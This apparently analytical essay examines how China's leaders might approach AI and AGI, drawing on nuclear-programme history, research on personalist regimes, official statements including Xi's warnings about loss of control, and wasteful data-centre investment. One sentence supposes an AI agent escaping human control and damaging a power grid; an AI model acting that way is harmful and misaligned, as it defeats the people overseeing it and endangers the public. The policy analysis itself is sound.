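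The state was also the only customer for a bomb, so if Mao had said no in January 1955, China would have had no nuclear weapons project. Chinese AI companies sell to businesses and the public and raise private money, so they would carry on even if Xi took no interest in them. A finance ministry also couldn't stop AI just by refusing to fund it, as Garbuzov helped to do with OGAS. China's leaders may never hold a single meeting at which they decide to build AGI. By the time they discuss it, several companies could be most of the way to building it, and the leaders would be choosing how to steer work that had already begun.

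AI is also far easier to spread. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and costly plants can make, while anyone can copy an open-weight model. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and China's dependence on American chips partly resembles its dependence on Soviet help in the 1950s. But when Khrushchev cut off that help, China needed a fixed amount of material and knowledge to finish a bomb, and once it had them it was a nuclear power for good. A frontier AI laboratory has so far needed more compute for each new generation of models. A model trained on an American rival's answers may also be out of date in six months, unlike the bomb design that Fuchs passed on.

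AI can also change who runs an economy or a government department, which nuclear weapons do little to affect. OGAS is therefore a better guide than the bomb to many of the arguments Chinese officials are likely to have about AI. That system would have changed who saw economic data and who used it to make decisions, as would an AI system that allocated budgets or loans. The 863 programme is probably the closest match for state support of AI research, because it spread money across several fields with commercial as well as military uses.

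The older cases apply more directly when the state is the customer. If Xi ordered a secret military AI project, he would be making the same kind of decision as Stalin and Brezhnev, and officials would control most of what he knew about it. Judging by the Soviet biological weapons programme, such a project could continue for years after its original purpose had faded, and a later leader might be unable to close it or tell foreign governments the truth about it.

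### The bias in famous cases

These six decisions are not a fair sample. Four are Soviet, and leaders approved five of the six proposals. Historians write about projects that mattered or left good records, and a project that officials dropped usually did neither. Iraq and Libya both failed to build a nuclear bomb, and including them would make authoritarian governments look less capable.

Famous cases can make crash programmes seem a more common response to foreign advances than they are. Suppose an authoritarian government notices 100 foreign advances in technology, starts a crash programme after five of them and ignores the rest. If historians write only about the five, every famous case will show a shock followed by rapid mobilisation, although the government mobilised only 5% of the time. We can learn from these cases how leaders have mobilised, but not how likely they are to do so after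 the next American breakthrough.

Hindsight also affects which refusals people remember. OGAS is famous largely because ARPANET grew into the internet. In 1970 the Politburo was turning down an expensive accounting system. If ARPANET had remained a tool for a few universities, hardly anyone would now call the refusal a strategic mistake.

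## Do personalist regimes take more risks and run worse projects?

Political scientists have tested whether personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates, behave differently from regimes in which a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader. To avoid much of the bias that comes from studying only famous cases, they count every country over many years, including those that never started a war or a weapons programme. The results suggest that personalist leaders are more willing to start dangerous ventures. Case studies of nuclear programmes suggest that many of them also manage their projects badly.

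### Starting conflicts

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government start military disputes. She argued that this depends partly on whether anyone inside the regime can punish a leader for a bad decision, and whether those people are civilians or officers. After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, President Leopoldo Galtieri's fellow officers removed him within days. Saddam Hussein fought Iran for eight years, then invaded Kuwait and lost, and stayed in power until a foreign army overthrew him in 2003.

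Weeks found that civilian regimes with a powerful elite are no more belligerent overall than democracies. Officers are less sceptical of force than civilian elites, so a junta is less likely to hold its leader back. In a personalist regime nobody can reliably stop a belligerent leader, and the people who win power in such regimes tend to be readier to use force. Military strongmen may also find war more attractive because they often expect exile, prison or death if they fall, and a war might save them.

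Lai and Slater's *Institutions of the offensive* (2006), which covers disputes from 1950 to 1992, argues that scholars had focused too much on how far one person dominates a regime and too little on which institutions keep it in power. It argues that a regime that rests on an army is more likely to start disputes than one that rests on a party, whoever leads it. Personalism is also hard to measure, because experts judge how dominant a leader is, and a leader who has just gone to war against his advisers' wishes will look more dominant than one who listened to them.

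### Seeking nuclear weapons

Most early studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that these studies missed a real difference because they treated all autocracies alike.

"Making It Personal: Regime Type and Nuclear Proliferation" argues that personalist dictators have a special reason to want nuclear weapons, because a strong army might overthrow them. Saddam feared a coup so much that he restricted communication even between his senior officers. A nuclear programme offers protection against foreign enemies while leaving the new military power with scientists, who can't easily turn it against the ruler. Personalist dictators also face fewer people who can object to the cost. North Korea kept paying for its programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved.

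A January 2012 draft of the paper covers 1946 to 2009. Way and Weeks scored each regime with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether specialists regard the politburo as a rubber stamp. They used two differing lists of when countries had nuclear weapons programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were seeking nuclear weapons in 7% of the years they existed and other regimes in 2.1%; on the other, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%. After they adjusted for each country's wealth, military resources and number of neighbours, the odds that a personalist regime was seeking nuclear weapons were about five or six times those for other regimes.

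These figures can mislead because they count the years countries spent seeking nuclear weapons. A slow programme adds many years, while a country that succeeds drops out of the data. On one list, Libya counts as seeking the bomb from 1970 to 2003, so its failure alone adds more than 30 years. If personalist regimes were only slower at building nuclear weapons, they would seem keener to get them than they were.

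Way and Weeks therefore also estimated how likely a country was to start a programme in a given year if it had not already done so. In their basic model, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely to start one as other regimes. If an ordinary regime had a 0.2% chance of starting one each year, its chance over 20 years would be about 4%. A personalist regime's chance would be 0.5% each year, or nearly 10% over 20 years.

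The estimate of 2.5 is much less certain than the comparison of years. The two lists contain only 17 and 15 programme starts, and not every version of the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Changing a few judgements about which leaders were personalist, or when a programme began, could shift the estimate a good deal.

A leader's history may matter as well as the type of regime. Using data on leaders from 1945 to 2000, Yukawa found that those who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But this may be because people who study abroad already differ from those who stay at home.

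### Why many programmes fail

According to Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), at least half of the nuclear weapons projects that governments launched after 1970 definitely failed, and the successful ones usually took far longer than expected. This is odd, because the basic technology dates from the 1940s and knowledge of it had spread widely.

Jacques Hymans blames the way governments treated their scientists. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he said that most of the dedicated projects up to the 1960s were efficient because those states had professional bureaucracies, which encouraged scientists and engineers to work to a high standard. Most later projects were in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where rulers govern through personal favour and rules count for little. When such a ruler interferes, he damages the scientists' professionalism, and they put more effort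 into pleasing him and less into telling him which design won't work. A professional bureaucracy can absorb some of this interference, as a review of his book for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF explains.

Yugoslavia and China are two of his main cases. Josip Broz Tito began a nuclear energy programme in the 1940s, but it was badly organised and lost scientists to the West. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to build one, but they never did. In China, Mao pushed hard for the bomb but left the management to Marshal Nie Rongzhen. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), reviewing the book, credits Nie with a genius for organisation. He had enough freedom to make good use of his scientists' skill and patriotism.

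Projects after 1970 differed in other ways. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect that year, and export controls and inspections later became stricter. Many of the countries still trying were poorer than the early nuclear powers. Hymans accepts that outside controls have had some effect in recent years but considers the states' internal problems more important. These causes are hard to separate with so few projects.

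### Iraq and Libya

In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used archives and interviews with scientists and officials to compare two of the best-known failures, the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear weapons programmes. Foreign isolation and lack of money don't explain these failures well. According to Asmussen's review of the book, both programmes were well funded and both countries received outside help, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work.

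According to Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi had weakened state institutions to make themselves safer, which left them unable to manage their nuclear programmes or check their progress. Hymans instead blames rulers for meddling too much. Both problems can occur in the same project, because a dictator who has dismantled the offices that would have audited his scientists may have no way to intervene except through sudden orders and threats.

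Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon and Libya did not come close. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* page attributes much of the difference to state capacity. Qaddafi had dismantled more of the ordinary government than Saddam had, and Libya had far fewer trained people to begin with. Foreign force also played a larger part in Iraq's failure. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Gulf War stopped the programme in 1991. Without that war, Saddam's personalist regime might have got the bomb.

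### How much one leader matters

If dominant leaders shape what their governments do, replacing one should make a visible difference. This is usually hard to test, because countries often replace their leaders when something is already going wrong. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so they work as a natural experiment.

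They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 57 suitable deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. Growth always varies, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. The variance of the change was about 31% higher than chance would produce. In the simplest version of their model, that means a typical change of about 4.3 percentage points, compared with about 3.8 from chance alone.

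From this small difference they inferred that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make an economy more than a fifth larger after ten years. They detected no effect for democratic leaders. Average growth didn't change after the deaths, because some successors did better and others did worse. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after he died.

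Jones and Olken found that the effect was strong in autocracies without political parties and absent in those with parties. That would suggest that the leader matters less in a country like China, although Mao, one of their most striking examples, also had a party. The groups are small, so this result is tentative. They also found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that they could easily have missed a change.

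Later research gives more support to the general finding that leaders matter than to the idea that we can identify the good ones. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a different test for whether apparent leader effects could be due to chance, and again found significant effects, particularly outside democracies. But Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported that significant contributions were no more common among non-democratic leaders than among democratic ones. Growth is more erratic in autocracies, which could hide even large individual effects, so leaders there may matter a great deal even though we can rarely prove that a particular one did.

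*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) is the most direct recent test of how personalism affects economic growth. It compares regimes using eight sets of growth figures, eight ways of identifying autocracies and six measures of personalism. In the comparisons where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the loss was concentrated in personalist regimes. Dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. The likely causes of the penalty include low private investment, poor public services and conflict. However, whether the penalty appears at all depends on which measure of personalism is used, according to a summary of the paper by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

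### Starting and finishing

Personalist leaders may therefore be more likely to start a risky programme and less able to finish it. Suppose that over 20 years, 40 of 1,000 ordinary regimes and 100 of 1,000 personalist ones start a nuclear programme, roughly in line with the earlier example. If 60% of the ordinary regimes' programmes succeed and only 24% of the personalist regimes' programmes do, each group ends up with 24 nuclear powers, but the personalist group has 76 failed programmes and the ordinary group has 16.

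The success rates are invented, but they illustrate why Way and Weeks's argument is compatible with Hymans's. The number of programmes that dictators start is a poor predictor of how many will work. Foreign governments often can't tell which programmes will work, though, and may attack one that was failing anyway.

Both tendencies could have the same cause. A leader who removes everyone able to refuse him also loses the people who would have told him a project was in trouble. A badly run AI project might do harm even if it never succeeded, if managers also hid safety incidents.

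### How far this applies to China

Weeks and Way's measure of personalism depends on the leader as well as the regime. It counts Mao as personalist but not Jiang Zemin, although the same party governed under both. China under Xi is a borderline case. He would probably score well above Jiang on whether the politburo is a rubber stamp, but he would score lower on other questions because he has no heir from his own family and has not built a private army.

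The evidence on conflict is equally hard to apply to China. If Lai and Slater are right, the party's civilian organisation should make China less inclined to start conflicts, even under a dominant leader. If Weeks is right, China's willingness to start them depends on whether anyone could punish Xi for losing. Xi has not started a war since he took power in 2012, although Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020.

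China seems much better at finishing projects than Iraq or Libya were. Way and Weeks stress that a personalist ruler can have a capable bureaucracy, as in Stalin's Soviet Union. They classify both Stalin and Mao as personalist, and both got the bomb. A dominant leader can also, it seems, ruin one policy while leaving the experts alone on another. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise at high speed, helped to cause a famine in the same years that Nie's scientists were making progress.

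China today has far more trained people and better-organised ministries than it had under Mao, so it could combine a personalist leader's readiness to start a large AI project with the ability to carry it out. But leaders can weaken institutions over time. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* describes personalist leaders as dominating decisions at the expense of the formal state. China's ministries still bargain over policy, so the damage so far seems limited.

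The reasons for wanting nuclear weapons also only partly apply to AI. Seeking the bomb can bring sanctions, so a leader can pursue it more easily if nobody at home can object. AI brings commercial benefits, and governments of every type are building it. Very advanced AI could also threaten the leader at home in a way a bomb can't. A personalist leader could therefore be keener than other autocrats to get the bomb but more wary of an AI laboratory he can't check.

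In China, a secret military AI project would probably be the most vulnerable to the problems that Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer describe. Xi's purges of the army have given its officers good reason to report success. Private laboratories are better protected for now, because their own engineers make most of the technical decisions and outsiders can test the models they release.

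## What do China's leaders believe about AGI, and how can outsiders tell?

Whether Xi would order a big AI project depends partly on what he thinks AI can become. He might think AGI is possible but decades away, or that it is close but will matter mainly for economic growth. A leader has good reason to commit a large part of the country's resources to AGI only if he thinks it is both close and decisive. People who follow AI call someone with both beliefs "AGI-pilled". Xi's main published remarks on AI contain no forecast of when AGI might arrive, so outsiders have to infer his beliefs from official wording and government actions.

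### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The timing suggests that the plan was a reaction to AlphaGo, although China had already set up large state funds for chips in 2014.

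The plan's research topics included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (Johnson's translation in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, 2025). At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi did not mention AGI, but he called AI a "key strategic lever" in global competition and urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers".

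In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic. According to the debate, China's top leaders first used the term AGI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when a Politburo meeting stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence". But a couple of months later, an article in the party's newspaper, People's Daily, referred to the meeting and explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to AI built for one. The industry ministry also made AGI a funding priority, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it had in mind included data centres with just 1,024 AI chips.

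DeepSeek got a warmer response. Within weeks of its success in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and in its next annual work report the government promoted the use of large models but promised nothing for AGI.

At the second study session, in April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in Webster and Loke's collection, was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. The official summary mentioned neither large language models nor AGI. ChinaTalk's contributor saw more change, mainly in the language on managing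 risk, but also in a passage on international cooperation and a mention of practical applications in the summary's title.

That August the State Council issued its AI Plus plan for putting AI into industry, science and public services, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan predicted a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". Johnson writes that it set targets linked to AGI, but the passages he quotes from it don't contain the term.

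### What the Chinese term means

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "general-purpose" and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", so the phrase can describe ChatGPT, which answers questions on almost any subject, as well as a future system that could do most of what people can.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides policy until 2030, made this ambiguity important. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* uses a translation in which the government wants to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan translates the same term as "general-purpose AI".

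Qian thinks it was safe to read the term that way in 2017 but no longer is, because the new plan deals with "general-purpose large models" separately in its next sentence. Her translation seems better, since Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models and it would be odd to tell researchers to explore pathways towards them.

Both writers still think the government sees AGI as a long-term goal. The term does not appear in the plan's executive summary or in the government's 2026 work report, which came out the same month. By contrast, Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

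### Xi's warning about loss of control

Xi has said more about the dangers of AI than about AGI. In July 2026 he spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time since it began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). He said that AI must be "always under human control" and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official English text).

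Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. In January, he had used the phrase about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session. Older official texts called for AI to be "controllable", which can also mean politically obedient or independent of foreign suppliers. "Loss of control" more clearly describes AI systems that stop doing what people want.

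This doesn't show that Xi expects AGI soon. An AI agent could escape control and damage a power grid without being as capable as a person. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech also seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, suggests that China has to show concern about safety if it wants to lead on AI governance, now that its models are close to the frontier.

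Translation can affect how advanced Xi seems to think AI is. In the official English text, he asks "How to get along with thinking machines?", as if such machines already existed. The newsletter Sinocism printed its own translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), beside the Chinese. In that version, the question begins "when machines begin to think", which is closer to the original.

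### Statements since the speech

Chinese leaders have since kept to the same two themes, using AI in the economy and keeping AI under control. Two weeks after the speech, the Politburo again called for AI Plus and better AI governance in its instructions on the economy, according to People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026). In guidelines on 9 October, the party and the cabinet promised breakthroughs in AI theory but threatened to punish officials for big losses from "blind investment", as The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports.

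A week later the cabinet called AI a "key variable" for the future and said practical uses should drive innovation, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. In November, Li Qiang told a conference in Wuzhen that humans must stay in control of intelligent machines (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026).

On 18 November Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that innovation, including in AI, could drive the region's growth, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. The next day he told President Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither report mentions AGI as a goal.

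American accounts make Xi sound more interested in very advanced AI. The White House said in September that he and Trump had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November Trump said that Xi liked the term (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). But a Chinese spokesperson still called the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi may have accepted the term only to be polite to Trump, who likes it.

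### Is AGI already a central goal?

Specialists draw three different conclusions from this record. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that AGI is already central to Chinese strategy. His best evidence comes from local government. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme for several branches of AGI research. The Five-Year Plan, published five months after Johnson's article, uses wording close to that of the Beijing city measures, which supports his claim that local goals have moved up to national policy.

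Johnson's argument about Xi is weaker. He says Xi's 2018 remarks assumed an ambition to build AGI without naming it, and he calls the April 2025 session a "tacit endorsement". If Xi's silence about AGI counts as evidence that he wants it, almost nothing Xi says could prove Johnson wrong. Local governments compete for companies and funding, so they have reason to use a fashionable term like AGI for ordinary projects. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the details of local AGI policies mostly concern things like healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

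### Or does spreading AI come first?

In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that Chinese leaders care far more about getting AI into wide use than about AGI. His main evidence is the April 2025 study session, where Xi talked about upgrading industry, government procurement and teaching people to use AI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a similar view in her piece for the collection. She noted that after ChatGPT the government tried to make computing power and data easier to get across the country and did not put key resources behind a few favored AGI developers. The October 2026 cabinet meeting fits this view well.

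But a government can both spread AI through the economy and pursue AGI. Companies that sell AI services earn money for research, and Johnson argues the two goals support each other. Paul Triolo, commenting on the same study session, thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. The emphasis on adoption is good evidence of what leaders want now, but weaker evidence of what they would do if AGI seemed close.

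### Or is Beijing just curious?

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She says interest in AGI comes mostly from scientists and companies and is gradually reaching the leadership. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI would have to cope with physical surroundings and people as well as process data. The Five-Year Plan's references to robots and groups of cooperating AI agents resemble what Chinese AI scientists had been saying about AGI in the previous two years.

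Many of these scientists disagree with the leading American laboratories about how to reach AGI. The American laboratories expect to use AI to write code and do AI research. In the Chinese scientists' approach, a model that understands images and sound as well as text predicts what an action will do, carries it out through a robot and learns from the result. Qian thinks this approach suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Learning from the physical world is slow, so a Chinese race for AGI might look like a huge investment in robots.

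The wording could also be similar because scientists borrow officials' phrases to get funding. Qian herself describes state-backed laboratories that use AI Plus to justify research on AGI. Her reading is also hard to disprove, because "curious" fits almost any mixture of evidence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how two official documents could still favour it. Suppose someone starts out thinking the three readings are equally likely, and gives these chances that each document would read as it does:

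| Reading | Five-Year Plan says to explore AGI | Work report omits AGI | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is a central goal | 90% | 30% | 21% |
| Spreading AI comes first | 40% | 90% | 29% |
| Curious but not committed | 90% | 70% | 50% |

The Five-Year Plan alone would leave the first and third readings tied at 41%. The work report separates them, because a government with AGI as a central goal would probably have mentioned it there. The final figures imply too much confidence, though, because the same leadership approved both documents in the same month, so they are not really independent evidence. Qian's reading fits the public record best, but that record reveals little about what Xi says in private.

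### AI research that nobody calls AGI

Qian also warns that Chinese laboratories could move towards recursive self-improvement without using the term. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of AI agents at work back into training. The institute claimed the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as a contribution to AI Plus. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that other Chinese firms regard as purely commercial, claimed AI was writing 80% of its new code.

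Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating code and research saves money whatever a company believes about AGI.

These claims come from the organisations themselves and don't show that AI can replace their researchers. A new network design may be no better than existing ones, and people still have to decide what code to write. But Qian's point means outsiders who search official speeches for mentions of AGI could miss real progress. China's leaders could miss it too if officials report the work as progress on AI Plus.

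### Budgets, appointments, chips and interviews

Party staff choose the wording of official texts carefully, so a new phrase such as "loss of control" is probably significant. But leaders also tailor these texts to their audience. Xi's Shanghai speech was partly an appeal to developing countries, so he would have had reason to leave out any plan to dominate the world with AGI.

Budgets are harder to fake, but they show what a government buys more clearly than why it buys it. China's third national chip fund, worth $47 billion, would make sense whether the country's leaders wanted AGI, better weapons or a car industry that didn't need foreign chips.

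Appointments are even more ambiguous. Toner took the choice of Zheng, an older specialist in computer vision, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the latest AI, while Qian took it as the clearest example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence. ChinaTalk's contributor noted that both experts who had lectured the Politburo on AI had spoken about its risks, and that the first, Gao Wen, had co-written a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI.

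How China uses its scarce chips may be the best evidence, because a chip that trains an experimental model can't serve paying customers at the same time. In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic says China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among many small data centres. The believer blames American export controls for the lack of big clusters. The Five-Year Plan is inconclusive because it calls both for a national network to make fuller use of existing chips, which should help many ordinary users, and for exploring very large clusters, which would suit a laboratory trying to build AGI.

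People may say things in interviews that they won't publish, but researchers mostly get to meet academics and company staff. A reader who had taken part in unofficial talks on AI reported meeting more sceptics than believers, in a comment under ChinaTalk's debate. Company founders are easier to quote but have a commercial interest in what they say about AGI. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, for example, set out his path to AGI just before the company went public.

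### How well do outsiders predict closed leaderships?

Specialists have often failed to foresee particular decisions, such as Putin's invasion of Ukraine and the AI talks between China and the United States in September 2026. The following month, a meeting of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee revealed wider purges than expected, according to the Chinese politics specialist Neil Thomas. He estimated attendance at 74%, the lowest since Mao's time (Independent en Español's *China asciende a un general al Politburó y busca reforzar la disciplina*).

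Forecasts of the general direction of policy may be more accurate. In July 2026 Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, predicted that the Chinese government would tighten AI regulation while continuing to support open-source models. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but exempted anything that developers had already made public. Her forecast was only partly right, because she had mainly expected stricter testing and limits on what companies could release.

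Two of the three readings can also serve as rough forecasts of the Five-Year Plan; Qian wrote hers after the plan came out. Johnson wrote in October 2025 that AGI had become an explicit policy goal. The plan did include AGI, but less prominently than his argument would suggest. Rinehart's emphasis on adoption matched most of the plan but not its call to explore AGI.

We can't tell from these few cases how often specialists are right, especially because people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true. But the cases do suggest more caution about claims that Xi will or won't make a particular decision than about claims about the overall direction of Chinese policy.

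### Signs that would separate the readings

ChinaTalk's debate ends by suggesting that a sudden concentration of resources, together with a change in official tone, could signal a race for AGI. The three readings lead to different expectations about several things that outsiders can at least partly observe:

| What to watch | If AGI is a central goal | If spreading AI comes first | If leaders are only curious |
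|---|---|---|---|
| Annual work reports | An AGI target with a date and an agency in charge | Targets for adoption only | AGI appears in long-term plans but not annual ones |
| Advanced chips | A few laboratories get most of them, even if other companies run short | Cloud providers and ordinary businesses get most of them | Several research groups get modest amounts |
| What officials get credit for | Advances in the most capable models | Factories and public services that use AI | Mostly adoption, with some research prizes |
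| Response to a big American advance | Emergency funding and a single body in charge | More support for cheap Chinese models | Another study session and more research grants |

Giving most chips to a few laboratories would be the most convincing sign that China's leaders are prioritizing AGI, because it would hurt businesses that the government wants to help. A new slogan would be weaker evidence because it would require almost no sacrifice. A secret project might be harder to detect, but outsiders could notice if leading researchers stopped publishing and their laboratories stopped releasing models. Those changes would be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to keep expensive models private.

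Outsiders need to test separately whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI and whether they want AGI, since either could be true without the other. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or just to tighter regulation of the industry. Funding for research on how to keep very capable systems under human control would suggest that Chinese leaders expect such systems to exist, while more rules on what chatbots may say would not.

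## How do authoritarian leaders decide what to spend on AI?

Xi can make AI a national priority, but private investors, local officials and state bankers decide where most of the money goes, and they don't all want the same thing.

### Where Chinese AI companies get their money

Private capital pays for much of the work on AI models in China. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Shih told Patel he thought its money came mainly from private financial investors. The central government has large investment funds, including the chip fund. Local governments run their own venture funds, often with borrowed money, and borrow to buy land and build science parks for AI. Hardware companies depend more on this local money than DeepSeek did.

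State banks lend to companies and local governments. They have plenty to lend because capital controls make it hard for Chinese savers to invest abroad. Deposits paid only about 1% interest when Shih spoke in 2025.

Bankers can't easily tell whether a chip company has good technology, so according to Shih, they send the company's proposal to the industry ministry, MIIT, where an expert panel approves or rejects it. Neither the bankers nor the experts are risking their own money.

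Shih argues that this system rewards output over profit. In an invented example, one robot maker sells ten robots a year at a profit of $50,000 each, while another sells 10,000 at a loss of $1,000 each. A private investor would prefer the first company, but a state bank would prefer the second if the government had called robotics a strategic industry.

A project can be worth funding even if it loses money. For example, a Chinese chip that sells at a loss could still be useful if the United States cut off the alternatives. But Shih thinks the system wastes far more than private investors do. His impression is that there are perhaps a dozen failures for every success, though private venture funds also expect most of their companies to fail. He counts Huawei as a success that received a lot of state funding, but says private money mainly financed the carmaker BYD and the phone maker Xiaomi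 at the start. The panels have also had problems with corruption. Shih said the authorities arrested dozens of people at MIIT over bogus semiconductor projects.

### Idle data centres and Xi's warnings

Data centres are the clearest example of waste. In 2021 China's planning ministry, the NDRC, announced Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan to build data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap and the weather is cool. After ChatGPT's success, local governments and companies rushed to build. They announced more than 500 new projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone.

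Many Chinese data centres had too few customers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that some in western China were using only 20–30% of their capacity, against an official target of more than 60%. Guizhou, which officials often held up as a model, had not made a profit on its data centres despite huge subsidies. Developers scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023, and the NDRC banned small computing projects that relied on local government money, as Tom's Hardware reported.

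Shih attributes the overbuilding to kickbacks from big projects, which local officials can share with superiors in return for promotion. Other scholars think officials win promotion for the investment itself. Either incentive would give officials a reason to build a data centre that nobody needed.

Xi has repeatedly complained about provinces rushing into the same industries. In July 2025 he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A month later an NDRC official promised to avoid "disorderly competition", according to Fortune (2025). On 20 January 2026 Xi told ministers and provincial leaders that "we must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once", as translated in Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

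That article treats the January remark as a warning about AI. In the Chinese text of the speech, which the party journal Qiushi published in April, the sentence is about "new quality productive forces", the party's term for advanced industries in general. The speech also told officials planning infrastructure to compare costs with returns and not to build so far ahead of need that they wasted money. That advice clearly applies to data centres, but Xi didn't single them out.

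The competition continued anyway. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July, towns and counties were winning data centres away from some major cities. In October Xi visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, and again warned against blind competition. But he also told officials there to finish the remaining projects on schedule, according to Lianhe Zaobao. A local official who wanted to build could cite that instruction and ignore the warning.

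The city of Ulanqab is one of the successes. According to Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026), it supports model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu, and a fast cable connects it to Beijing. Xinhua is a state news agency and has reason to flatter the city, but even by its figures, the local computing industry's revenue grew by only 12% in the first half of 2026, while its investment grew by 39% and its electricity use by 90%.

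Customers occupied 71.4% of data-centre racks nationally at the end of June, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). That figure overstates how much computing capacity is in use, because customers can rent chips and leave them idle. If rented chips ran 60% of the time, for example, only about 43% of the capacity would be in use.

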